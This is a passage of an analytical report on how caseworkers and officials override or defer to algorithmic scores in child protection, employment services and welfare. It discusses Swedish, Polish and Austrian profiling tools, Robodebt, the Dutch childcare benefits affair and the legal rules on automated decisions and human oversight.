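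The data cover about 130,000 observations, one for each child in each report, from October 2020 to September 2023. The researchers report that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to send more of those they did investigate to a less intrusive kind of assessment, but that it had no similar detectable effect for high-risk reports. The main regressions use far fewer observations. In an analysis of 6,845 observations, which compares teams that used the tool with teams that didn't, use lowered the chance of investigating a low-risk report by about 9 percentage points. But teams chose whether to use the tool, so the reports they opened it for may have differed from the others. In an analysis of about 22,800 observations, which looks only at whether the score was available, the fall was about 4 points and less certain.

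Morning and afternoon meetings also differed in ways unrelated to the score. After the tool's launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the score mainly spared low-risk families. Comparing the same meetings before the launch could show whether mornings had always been different. The paper's abstract describes this kind of design, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible. The estimates therefore depend heavily on statistical adjustments for the supervisor, the date and the type of report.

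Haim and Vaithianathan's morning and afternoon study is probably separate evidence from Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado, although the paper doesn't name its county. The trial began in November 2020, more than a year before the county in the study had a tool. Black children made up 17 percent of the children in the study, compared with about 4 percent in the trial county, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Vaithianathan's team develops tools of this kind, so the two studies are not fully independent.

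Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects faded over time, though they publish no table of this result. Teams were using the tool more often by then, so they hadn't stopped opening it. They may have learned what sort of family gets a low score and begun to close such reports without needing the score, or they may have looked at the score out of habit and ignored it. The records would look the same in both cases. An agency could tell which had happened by asking teams to guess each score before opening it, since only teams that had learned from the tool would improve at guessing.

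## Overrides in employment services

Employment services can track what happens after an override more easily than child protection agencies can, because payroll tax records show who found a job, whatever the caseworker decided. But the records don't show whether a training course led to the job. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) used the way the Swedish Public Employment Service books meetings to estimate how its caseworkers' overrides affected employment.

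### The Swedish profiling tool

In 2022, the service's tool combined 26 facts about each jobseeker, such as age, education, past unemployment and the median income in their postcode area, into a score for their chance of finding work within six months. The score and the length of unemployment determined the recommendation. The tool recommended that people with good prospects search for work on their own. For others, it recommended either job search assistance, such as coaching and interview practice, from a private provider or intensive support, such as vocational or language training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score.

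The model was fairly weak. By the service's own count, it classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. Some of the data behind it were also wrong. When staff checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 percent contained notes of a job or full-time studies that were missing from the registers.

The tool also did not use jobseekers' answers about whether they expected to be working or studying within three months, which the service already collected. Van den Berg and colleagues found the answers to a very similar question more informative than caseworkers' forecasts. The caseworker had the jobseeker's answer, along with whatever else came up in the meeting, so she had a real chance to improve on the recommendation.

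### Comparing caseworkers with similar clients

Jobseekers book a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, and the service distributes the bookings unsystematically, so assignment is close to random. Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers and found that caseworkers who often overrode the statistical recommendation had nearly identical clients to those who rarely did. The caseworkers don't coach anyone or monitor job applications, so they affect a client's prospects mainly through the decision itself.

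She first asked whether caseworkers were better than the tool at picking out people who could find work on their own. Suppose each leaves 90 of 100 jobseekers to search alone. If 54 of the caseworker's 90 find work and 51 of the tool's 90 would have found work, the caseworker chose better. But the tool's 90 include people whom the caseworker sent on a programme, and the selective labels problem arises again because nobody knows how they would have done without it.

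Rambjer's solution relies on some caseworkers using programmes much less than others. Suppose that, among jobseekers whose scores exceed some threshold, caseworkers who leave 80 percent to search alone see 60 percent of those they leave alone find work, and caseworkers who leave 90 percent alone see 58 percent find work. Extending the line to 100 percent gives 56 percent, which estimates how many of these jobseekers would find work if none of them got a programme. Repeating this at different thresholds shows how the tool would have done if it had left the same share of people alone as each caseworker did. The method depends on the line continuing straight beyond the data. A cruder check, which assumed the best and then the worst about every missing outcome, gave a range too wide to be of much use.

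Among people left to search alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the tool. Compared with choosing at random, the tool raised the share by 1.8 points and the caseworkers raised it by 0.5. (One sentence in the paper puts the caseworkers below random choice, but its table, and the 71 percent of caseworkers who beat random choice, imply the opposite.)

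These differences are small partly because both the tool and the caseworkers singled out only about one in ten people. The average chance of finding work was 55.6 percent. Even if the tenth singled out had all been jobseekers with only a 30 percent chance, the average among the rest would have been just 58.4 percent.

The service's own rules reduced accuracy almost as much as its caseworkers did. Ranking people purely by score would have beaten random choice by 2.8 points. Thresholds that varied with the length of unemployment reduced that advantage to 1.8 points, because they shifted places from high-risk people who had just lost their jobs to people who had been unemployed for longer. Managers may have had good reasons for this, but an evaluation of caseworkers alone would not have shown the loss of accuracy.

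### What happened to people at the highest risk

Rambjer counts a decision as an override if it switches someone from searching alone to any programme, or the reverse. By that definition, caseworkers overrode 13.5 percent of recommendations. This is an average across three types of recommendation, which caseworkers treated differently, as the table shows for a slightly larger sample.

| Recommendation | Decisions | Searched alone | Job search assistance | Intensive support |
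| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search alone | 118,818 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Job search assistance | 7,068 | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Intensive support | 5,477 | 74% | 0% | 26% |

The tool recommended intensive support for people with the lowest scores, but about three quarters of them ended up looking for work on their own. Meanwhile, caseworkers gave intensive support to nearly 11,000 people who the tool predicted would manage without it.

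The 74 percent probably overstates how often caseworkers turned down the recommendation. The service's data do not record the decision itself, so Rambjer inferred it, mostly from whether the person started a programme within three months. Someone whose course began in the fourth month would count as searching alone, as would someone who found a job before the course began. Still, most people for whom the tool recommended the most help had not started any within three months. The study also excludes many people who are even further from work, because local offices handle those who need a translator or have no electronic ID.

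Near the threshold, the recommendation seems to have made no difference to whether jobseekers entered a programme. Jobseekers just below the threshold almost always got a different recommendation from those just above it, but were about as likely to enter a programme. Since caseworkers couldn't see the scores, they must have judged these cases on other grounds.

### The reasons caseworkers recorded

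Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance. Rambjer read and classified the reasons, most of which were free text. The table covers people whom caseworkers left to look for work alone, and the last column adds her estimated differences to the 55.6 percent average.

| Recorded reason | Jobseekers | Found full-time work within six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
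| Already working to some degree, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 79% |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Getting help from a transition organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 38% |
| Turned the programme down | 195 | 24% |

A job that starts next month is a broken-leg case in Meehl's sense. It is also one of the service's grounds for refusing someone a place on a programme, along with company board membership and help from a transition organisation. These three reasons account for almost three quarters of the overrides in the table. In these cases, the caseworkers were mostly applying eligibility rules that the tool did not include. If its recommendations had been binding, people would have received places they weren't entitled to.

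The 502 people with a "good chance of finding work" are a better test of judgement. They found work more often than average, although the tool had recommended help and most had been unemployed for at least six months. Rambjer takes this to suggest that poor forecasting can't explain all of the caseworkers' results. However, the evidence is limited. In a separate comparison of only 69 such cases, 35 percent of the weaker caseworkers' clients found work, compared with 56 percent of the stronger caseworkers' clients, and even the higher rate is no better than average.

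People who turned the programme down did worst. Caseworkers can insist on a programme, and a jobseeker who still refuses can lose benefits. In these 195 cases, caseworkers accepted the refusal, perhaps because a course rarely helps someone who doesn't want to be there. The figures can't show whether insisting would have helped.

### Did caseworkers choose people who would gain more?

Leaving high-risk people alone could be sensible if others would gain more from the same place. Rambjer expresses the agency's two aims in one formula. If y is a person's chance of finding work alone and g is the amount by which a programme would raise it, the value of giving them the place is

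α(1 − y) + (1 − α)g,

where α is the weight the agency puts on need. Suppose a programme would raise Anna's chance from 20 to 25 percent and Björn's from 40 to 60 percent. Anna has the greater need and Björn would gain more. The agency should choose Anna if α is above about 0.43 and Björn if it is lower. Ranking people by risk alone serves both aims only if those with worse prospects always gain more.

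If caseworkers were choosing people like Björn, their clients should have found more jobs overall. Rambjer tested this by comparing clients of caseworkers who overrode often with clients of those who rarely did. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered the share in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.4 to 2.4). Within 12 months, the estimated fall was 0.7 points (95 percent interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.7). Cumulative earnings were about 3 percent lower over both periods.

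Six months is a short time to judge a training course. People on a course have less time to look for work, so a caseworker who sends more clients on courses will see fewer of them in jobs at first. Rambjer found a similar, slightly smaller effect when she left out people who were on a programme at the time of the follow-up. She attributes most of the fall to who got the places rather than how many there were. But she could follow only some of the jobseekers for a full year, and none of them for two years.

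She also tried to separate the two kinds of override. The estimates suggest that sending people on programmes against the recommendation lowered their employment, but they are so imprecise that a small gain is also possible. The evidence is therefore too weak to support her conclusion that caseworkers gave extra places to people whom programmes harmed. The results do count against the idea that caseworkers were putting large, quick gains in employment ahead of need.

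Rambjer defended the study as part of her doctoral thesis in June 2026. Uppsala University's *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026) summarises the finding as a fall in overall employment. The evidence for that fall is strong at six months but not at twelve. A joint project by Fredriksson and Rambjer, also called *Prediction versus discretion*, is examining the same questions. In April 2023 the service replaced the tool with one that it rates as 75 percent accurate, and it now lets caseworkers override in any direction without approval. These changes may have altered the balance between tool and caseworker.

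### Immigrants and natives

The tool recommended programmes for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of people born in Sweden. Caseworkers placed 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of natives, narrowing the gap almost entirely by giving more places to natives. Rambjer describes the tool as biased against natives and credits caseworkers with correcting the bias, though with some loss of employment among natives.

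Her measure of bias is open to question. Under it, the shares of each group recommended for help are fair if they are inversely proportional to the groups' average chances of finding work. But a tool that recommends help only for the people at highest risk selects those with very poor prospects, and groups can differ far more in their share of such people than in their average chances. Suppose 12 of 100 immigrants and 5 of 100 natives have almost no chance of finding work without help, while the average chances are 50 and 58 percent. A perfectly accurate tool would recommend help for those 12 immigrants and 5 natives, but under her measure any ratio much above 6 immigrants to 5 natives counts as biased.

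Rambjer also writes that overrides left immigrants' employment unchanged. The estimate for immigrants is smaller than the loss estimated for natives, but its margin of error is wide enough to include that loss.

### How caseworkers' choices distort the records

A natural next step would be to replace a tool that predicts risk with one that recommends the programme likely to help each person most. An agency's records of who took which programme and what happened afterwards are the obvious data for this, but they can be very misleading, as *What Works for the Unemployed?*, a Danish study by Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, shows.

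Danish jobseekers are also assigned to caseworkers almost at random, and some caseworkers use classroom training more than others. Suppose one caseworker sends 30 of 100 clients to training and another sends 10 of 100. If 52 of the first caseworker's clients later have jobs and 50 of the second's do, the 20 extra training places produced two extra jobs, so each place raised the chance of having a job by 10 percentage points on average. This calculation assumes that the caseworkers affect employment only through training. It measures the effect on "compliers", people who would get training from one caseworker but not from the other.

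For compliers, training raised employment by 29 percent two years after they lost their jobs. A simple regression on the same records led to a different conclusion because the people who entered training differed from the rest in ways the records didn't show, which made training look less effective than it was.

Suppose, for example, that 200 jobseekers have identical records. A caseworker learns from talking to them that some are in a trade that is disappearing locally, and she sends the 100 hardest cases to training. Of these, 40 find jobs, compared with the 30 who would have found them without training. Of the 100 she doesn't send, 50 find jobs. Training helped ten more people find work, but the records show 40 percent employment with training and 50 percent without it.

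A model fitted to those records would recommend against training, and more records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The model could also recommend training for the wrong people. If caseworkers relied heavily on such conversations for factory workers but chose among office workers more or less at random, training would look harmful for factory workers and mildly useful for office workers. The model would then recommend training for the office workers, even if factory workers gained twice as much from it. Its recommendations would get worse as caseworkers got better at finding people with hidden problems.

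Caseworkers' past decisions are therefore hard to learn from, because they draw on the same unrecorded information that makes caseworkers' judgement useful. Recording that information would help, though caseworkers may not have been the only source of the difference, since jobseekers have a say in what they attend. An agency can also randomise some recommendations, as Sweden did for people close to the thresholds when it was testing its job search assistance. Caseworkers' private knowledge doesn't distort the resulting comparison, as long as the analysis groups everyone by the recommendation they were randomly assigned, whether or not it was followed.

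Humlum and colleagues found that jobseekers whose occupations were exposed to offshoring both lost more work and gained more from training than others. Their results also suggest caution about the Swedish estimates, which stop at 12 months. If Swedish courses take as long to help as the Danish training may, some of the places that caseworkers added could look better after two years.

### Poland's three profiles

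Swedish caseworkers rejected some recommendations more often than they accepted them. In Poland, which profiled jobseekers from 2014 to 2019, overrides were very rare. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person using 24 set questions and chose the answers from lists on a screen. Software then placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help available. People in the third profile, whom the system classed as furthest from work, could get very little help.

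Clerks could change the profile but had to justify doing so. According to early figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they changed fewer than one in a hundred profiles. Explanations for the low rate included lack of time, worry about supervisors' reactions, and a belief that the computer was more objective.

The profiles did not deserve that much trust. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a method for measuring traits through questionnaires. The designers had also based the formula on their prior assumptions rather than the results of their analyses.

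Having to give a reason can't by itself explain why Polish clerks accepted such profiles. Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason for rejecting job search assistance, and the service strongly advised them not to reject it, but they still did so about two thirds of the time. Many of their reasons, however, were easy to write and hard to dispute, such as "starts a job on Monday". A clerk who felt that a man was more capable than his answers implied would have needed more time to explain why and would have been easier to contradict. Requiring reasons may therefore discourage overrides based on tacit knowledge while hardly affecting those based on documents.

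*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later paper on the Polish scheme, argues that research on human oversight has focused on the mental errors that make people rely too much on computers. It identifies four other kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology. On this view, training clerks to be more sceptical would achieve little if they still had long queues and managers who disliked exceptions.

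The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. Clerks chose which listed answer best matched what the person had said, so a clerk who expected a profile she disagreed with could pick a different answer. The software would then produce the profile she wanted, and the records would show that she had accepted it. The American caseworkers who raised children's CANS ratings to secure higher payments did much the same thing.

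Poland abolished its profiling scheme in 2019 because of a legal defect, not because of its accuracy. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in statute which data the profiling used, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) trace other discrepancies between the law and the algorithm to decisions made behind the scenes during the algorithm's development.

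### Austria's planned model

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to divide jobseekers in a similar way, into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. It wanted to concentrate its more expensive programmes on the middle group and offer the low group a different kind of support. Counsellors were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and could assign them to a different group.

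Critics doubted that busy counsellors would often override the score, and Poland's experience gave some support to this doubt. They also objected that a published version of the formula lowered women's scores, and lowered them further for women with caring duties. Because the score would influence who got training, it could add to these women's disadvantage even if, as the developers could reply, the formula only described how employers had treated them in the past.

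In 2020, before the system's national launch, the Austrian data protection authority banned its use from the start of 2021. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban a few months later. In December 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision and sent the case back, because the lower court had not properly established how far counsellors' decisions would depend on the score.

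### What a jobseeker can contest

A jobseeker who disagrees with a decision needs to know what it was based on. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* examines the letters that the Swedish service sends about job search assistance. It includes a typical acceptance letter, which explains that the service compared the person's information with statistics to assess how "near" they were to the job market. The letter then lists the main factors: unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time.

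The letter doesn't show whether each factor counted for or against the person. A 45-year-old who has been unemployed for a year can't tell whether her age or her unemployment made her seem closer to work or further from it. The letter always lists the duration of unemployment first, regardless of its importance in her case. The software ranks the other factors with LIME, a method that varies a person's details slightly and fits a simple formula to the changes in the model's output. Such a ranking can identify influential factors without showing her what would have changed the decision.

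She could at least have a factual error corrected. If the service had the wrong level of education for her, a caseworker could update it and run the tool again. Rambjer found that 5 percent of the profiles caseworkers ran at the first meeting changed the recommendation. But the letter lists only a few of the 26 inputs, so a mistake in the others could easily go unnoticed.

A jobseeker also can't use the letter to challenge the threshold, which often decides the case. From September 2022, most people could get job search assistance only after 180 days of unemployment. Someone refused on day 120 would learn much more from "this programme is open to you after 180 days" than from a list of factors. She would know when to ask again, and that her dispute was with the service's policy rather than its estimate of her chances.

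People whom the service refuses have the most reason to appeal, but they get a written explanation only if they ask for one. The service generates this explanation automatically and instructs the caseworkers who sign the letters not to change it. If a caseworker refused someone because of something the person said in the meeting, an explanation built from the model's factors would leave out the real reason.

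Caseworkers judged that 502 Swedes had a good chance of finding work, although the tool had recommended assistance for all of them. Nearly two in five did not find full-time work within six months. A man in that group might have known that the interview his caseworker was counting on had already gone badly, and he could have told her if the letter had stated her reason.

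## Who holds the authority to decide in law and in practice

A person can have formal authority over a decision without actual authority, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority, or the reverse. Swedish caseworkers sign refusal letters but have almost no say over the reasons in them. Lene's caseworker in Denmark had no right to excuse her from half her job applications, but did it anyway.

Laws on automated decisions mostly deal with who has the formal authority to decide. How much protection these laws give depends on what the official can see, what she can change and what others can blame her for.

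### Home care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid money to pay carers who help people with disabilities to wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours each person received. They could award up to 48 hours a week in a programme for older people and 56 in one for younger people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state then merged the two programmes into ARChoices and ended the nurses' discretion. An algorithm sorted people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to an assessment, and the group determined the hours. Most people could now get fewer than 40 hours a week, though some, such as those who relied on a machine to breathe, could get more.

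The people who sued said their hours of care had fallen by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's summary of a state Supreme Court ruling in the case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* that most recipients went from about eight hours a day to about five.

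The nurses who assessed people in person didn't know how the 16-page algorithm turned the answers into hours, according to *ARChoices*, a briefing by De Liban's organisation, Legal Aid of Arkansas. Senior officials testified that they didn't understand the algorithm either and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Supervisors could hold a nurse responsible for a wrong answer on the form, but she didn't decide the hours.

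The state had less freedom than its formal role suggests. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. During the lawsuit, the federal agency wrote that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports. But De Liban maintained that the department could have gone back to the nurses' judgement, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court*.

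In May 2018, a judge ordered the department to stop using the formula because the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it (Associated Press, 2018). He did not rule that the formula was inaccurate or the hours too few, and the department could use it again once it had issued rules properly. A panel of legislators later backed such rules, although one legislator told recipients that the state did not want this system in future. The judge also held the department in contempt for violating his order, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding.

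There were technical errors too. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a contractor's software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which mostly lowered people's hours. Fixing the code would have helped those people but left everyone else with the hours the state had assigned to their group, and data cannot determine how much help a disabled person ought to get.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed officials from most cases. For years, the welfare department had compared the income people on benefits reported with what their employers told the tax office. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview, says that compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. From September 2016, the department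 sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to explain the discrepancies online.

If someone did not reply, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight. She owes nothing, but she gets a bill for $5,850, perhaps with a 10 percent penalty.

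The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging earnings could not by itself prove a debt. Lawyers at the ministry responsible for the legislation had already raised this problem in 2014. In an early pilot, about 60 percent of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

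Some officials could see what was wrong with Robodebt. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, she told her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and then her directors. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, but the inquiry found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that other public servants told the inquiry they had felt silenced, and that some left the service.

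Later in 2017, the department added a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but the official who carried it out worked under the same unlawful rule. Over the next three financial years, about 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations still relied on averaging. Appeals also changed little. In March 2017, a tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme.

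The recipients carried the burden of proof. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Accurate fortnightly pay data would have prevented most false debts, but it would still have been unfair to presume a debt until the recipient disproved it.

Holding officials responsible took much longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the inquiry had referred to the commission. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. These findings concern deception about the scheme and don't settle who was responsible for the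 debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a model to rate applications for the risk of errors or fraud. Officials then checked the highest-risk applications by hand.

The reviewer knew that the model had flagged the file but not why. She could not tell that one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. She also could not tell whether an oddity in the file was new evidence or one of the facts that had raised the score, so she risked counting the same evidence twice. Someone who knows only that a file is "high risk" also has a reason to keep looking until she finds a mistake.

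An official at the Dutch tax authority could ask parents for proof and stop their payments, but had much less power over how much they had to repay, because the authority read the law as all-or-nothing. A family that received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid €200 of its own share of the childcare costs might have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading until October 2019. Before then, an official who demanded less than the full amount would have been departing from what the courts said the law required.

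As with Robodebt, someone inside the authority objected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, advised that it had treated a group of around 300 families wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not act on her advice. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

The Dutch data protection authority found that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. Removing that factor would have made the selection of families fairer. But even if the model had flagged only parents who had made a mistake, those parents could still have faced a demand for €10,000 over a €200 mistake.

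### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A welfare agency will usually need to rely on the last exception. The safeguards must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and challenge the decision.

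A dispute about a loan has made it harder for an agency to avoid all this by having an official approve each result. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman whom a lender had turned down because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave the woman her score but refused to reveal how it had weighted the facts behind it. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, since lenders chose whom to lend to.

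The court ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the borrower could not get an explanation from either organisation. The credit agency would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

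It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to welfare. An agency that calculates its own score has the information that the bank lacked, so the argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker. But the court also gave "decision" a broad meaning, which would help a jobseeker whose support depends almost entirely on a score. The Austrian dispute over the AMS model raised the same question of how far counsellors' decisions would depend on the score. Child protection faces a further obstacle because the GDPR's preamble, which guides courts without binding them, says that such automated measures should not concern a child.

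Polish clerks almost never changed a profile, so they would probably have met the "draws strongly" test. Sweden is harder to classify because caseworkers there usually agreed with recommendations to let people search alone, but Rambjer's comparison of people near the threshold suggests that they might have made the same choices without the tool. A court that looked only at how often officials agree with a score could therefore wrongly conclude that they rely on it.

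### Oversight under the AI Act and UK law

The EU's AI Act regulates how developers and agencies arrange human oversight. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim such help. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

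- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it is working
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system

Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

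Article 14 might have helped the Dutch reviewers, who could not interpret flags that came without reasons. It would probably not have applied to Robodebt. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's division of a year's pay by 26 is such a rule. A claimant's protection under the Act therefore depends on which kind of system is used, even though a simple formula can do as much damage as a learned one.

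In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with a new test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The equivalent provisions for law enforcement, published as *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), apply the same test when someone reconsiders a decision, so a reviewer who merely consults the profile again may not count as meaningfully involved. They also let ministers specify by regulation what is or isn't meaningful involvement.

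The UK rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The word "meaningful" makes it harder for an agency to present a rubber stamp as a human decision. But failing the test now matters less, because the agency can often automate the decision openly if it provides the safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including the health records that many disability benefit decisions require.

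*Humans in the lead* (2026), by London's local government innovation office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and "more than a token gesture". It leaves councils to decide how much time and competence is enough. The UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance at the end of March 2026.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

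Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies. His argument has four premises:

1. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects the public only if the person can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
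3. The evidence suggests that people generally can't.
4. The condition still makes the algorithm seem safe, and it gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame for its errors.

He concludes that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review and approve the agency's case.

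The third premise is too general. The Polish override rates and experiments on automation bias support it, but Allegheny's screeners, who could check families' records themselves, often compensated for scores that were too low. Overseers' ability seems to depend on the conditions they work in, which still supports Green's demand for evidence about each system.

Robodebt illustrates the fourth premise well. The manual step of 2017 made the scheme look more careful, but officials kept using averaging. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney raises a related worry about the reforms since then. He thinks they protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes of such schemes.

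However, Green's remedy, institutional oversight, can fail in the same way. The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, and the departments cited the resulting report for years in the scheme's defence. The Ombudsman had relied heavily on an assurance that the scheme was lawful, while officials concealed how weak the legal basis was. In Arkansas, elected legislators approved rules for a formula that they said they didn't want to keep.

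Defenders of discretion can also reply that Lipsky's point about unforeseen situations applies to advance reviews as much as to rulebooks. Suppose a woman in Arkansas manages on 30 hours of care a week because her sister lives with her, and the sister goes into hospital. A nurse with discretion could add hours that day. A formula that didn't account for the sister's help would leave the woman in bed, even if the public had examined it carefully two years earlier. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Robodebt inquiry called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm.

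This reply is compatible with Green's argument. The nurse's discretion is worth keeping for the woman whose sister is in hospital, but the nurse's involvement doesn't show that the formula gives everyone else the right hours. An agency should let officials correct the formula's results, but it should have to justify the formula without relying on those corrections.

### What an official needs

To correct a wrong result, an official needs time to examine the case, enough information to recognise the error, the power to change the result and no reason to fear doing so. All four conditions must hold in the same case. If each independently holds in 80 percent of the cases where the system is wrong, the official can correct only 41 percent of its errors (0.8⁴).

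If a proper review of a suspected overpayment takes two hours, checking Robodebt's 20,000 letters a week would have needed 40,000 hours of work each week, or more than 1,000 full-time officers. The scheme's expected savings depended on not employing them. An agency cannot credibly promise human review when its business case allows almost no staff time for each case.

Access to reasons has to include the main facts behind the result and the records they came from. A Dutch reviewer could not have told from a list of factors alone whether the tax authority had recorded a parent's income correctly. Arkansas's nurses needed to see which answers had reduced a patient's hours of care, so that they could notice when the result made no sense.

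The power to change a result should include the power to suspend a payment demand while someone checks it, because a person may be unable to pay rent while waiting six months for a correction. It should also extend beyond the single case, since a compliance officer who cancelled one false Robodebt would have left the averaging rule in place for the next person. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it. Colleen Taylor had already used the channels available to her without stopping the scheme, so an agency also needs someone outside the programme's management who can halt it.

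Penalties can make a formal right to override worthless. Suppose an official would suffer ten times as much for a mistaken override as for following a mistaken recommendation. Overriding is in her own interest only if she is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure that the recommendation is wrong. Penalties can also be informal. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, a later conduct inquiry found that senior managers at the department were so intimidating that staff felt unable to raise risks.

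Supervisors should judge an override by whether it was reasonable given what the official knew at the time, whatever happened later. This is fairer than protecting every override, which would also protect officials who bend the rules for people they like. They should apply the same standard to decisions that followed the recommendation, because an official who ignored a payslip in the file has also made a mistake.

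An agency can test whether its officials have actual authority by adding old cases with known errors to their normal workload, without letting the results affect anyone's benefits. If officials miss the errors, the agency can find out whether they lacked time or information. If they notice the errors but approve the cases anyway, the agency should look at what happens to colleagues who don't approve such cases.

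## Keeping recommendations responsive to changing circumstances

An official may have the power to correct a result but not know that the score behind it is out of date. A score can go out of date when one person's circumstances change after they were recorded, for example because a violent father moves out or a jobseeker finds part-time work. The model may still weigh the facts correctly, but one of them is now wrong and the agency needs to update it. Child protection workers described this problem when they complained that scores missed recent events.

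A score can also go out of date through drift, a change after training in the population or in how its features relate to the outcome. The model may then give some facts the wrong weight even when every fact on file is correct, so updating a person's records won't fix the problem.

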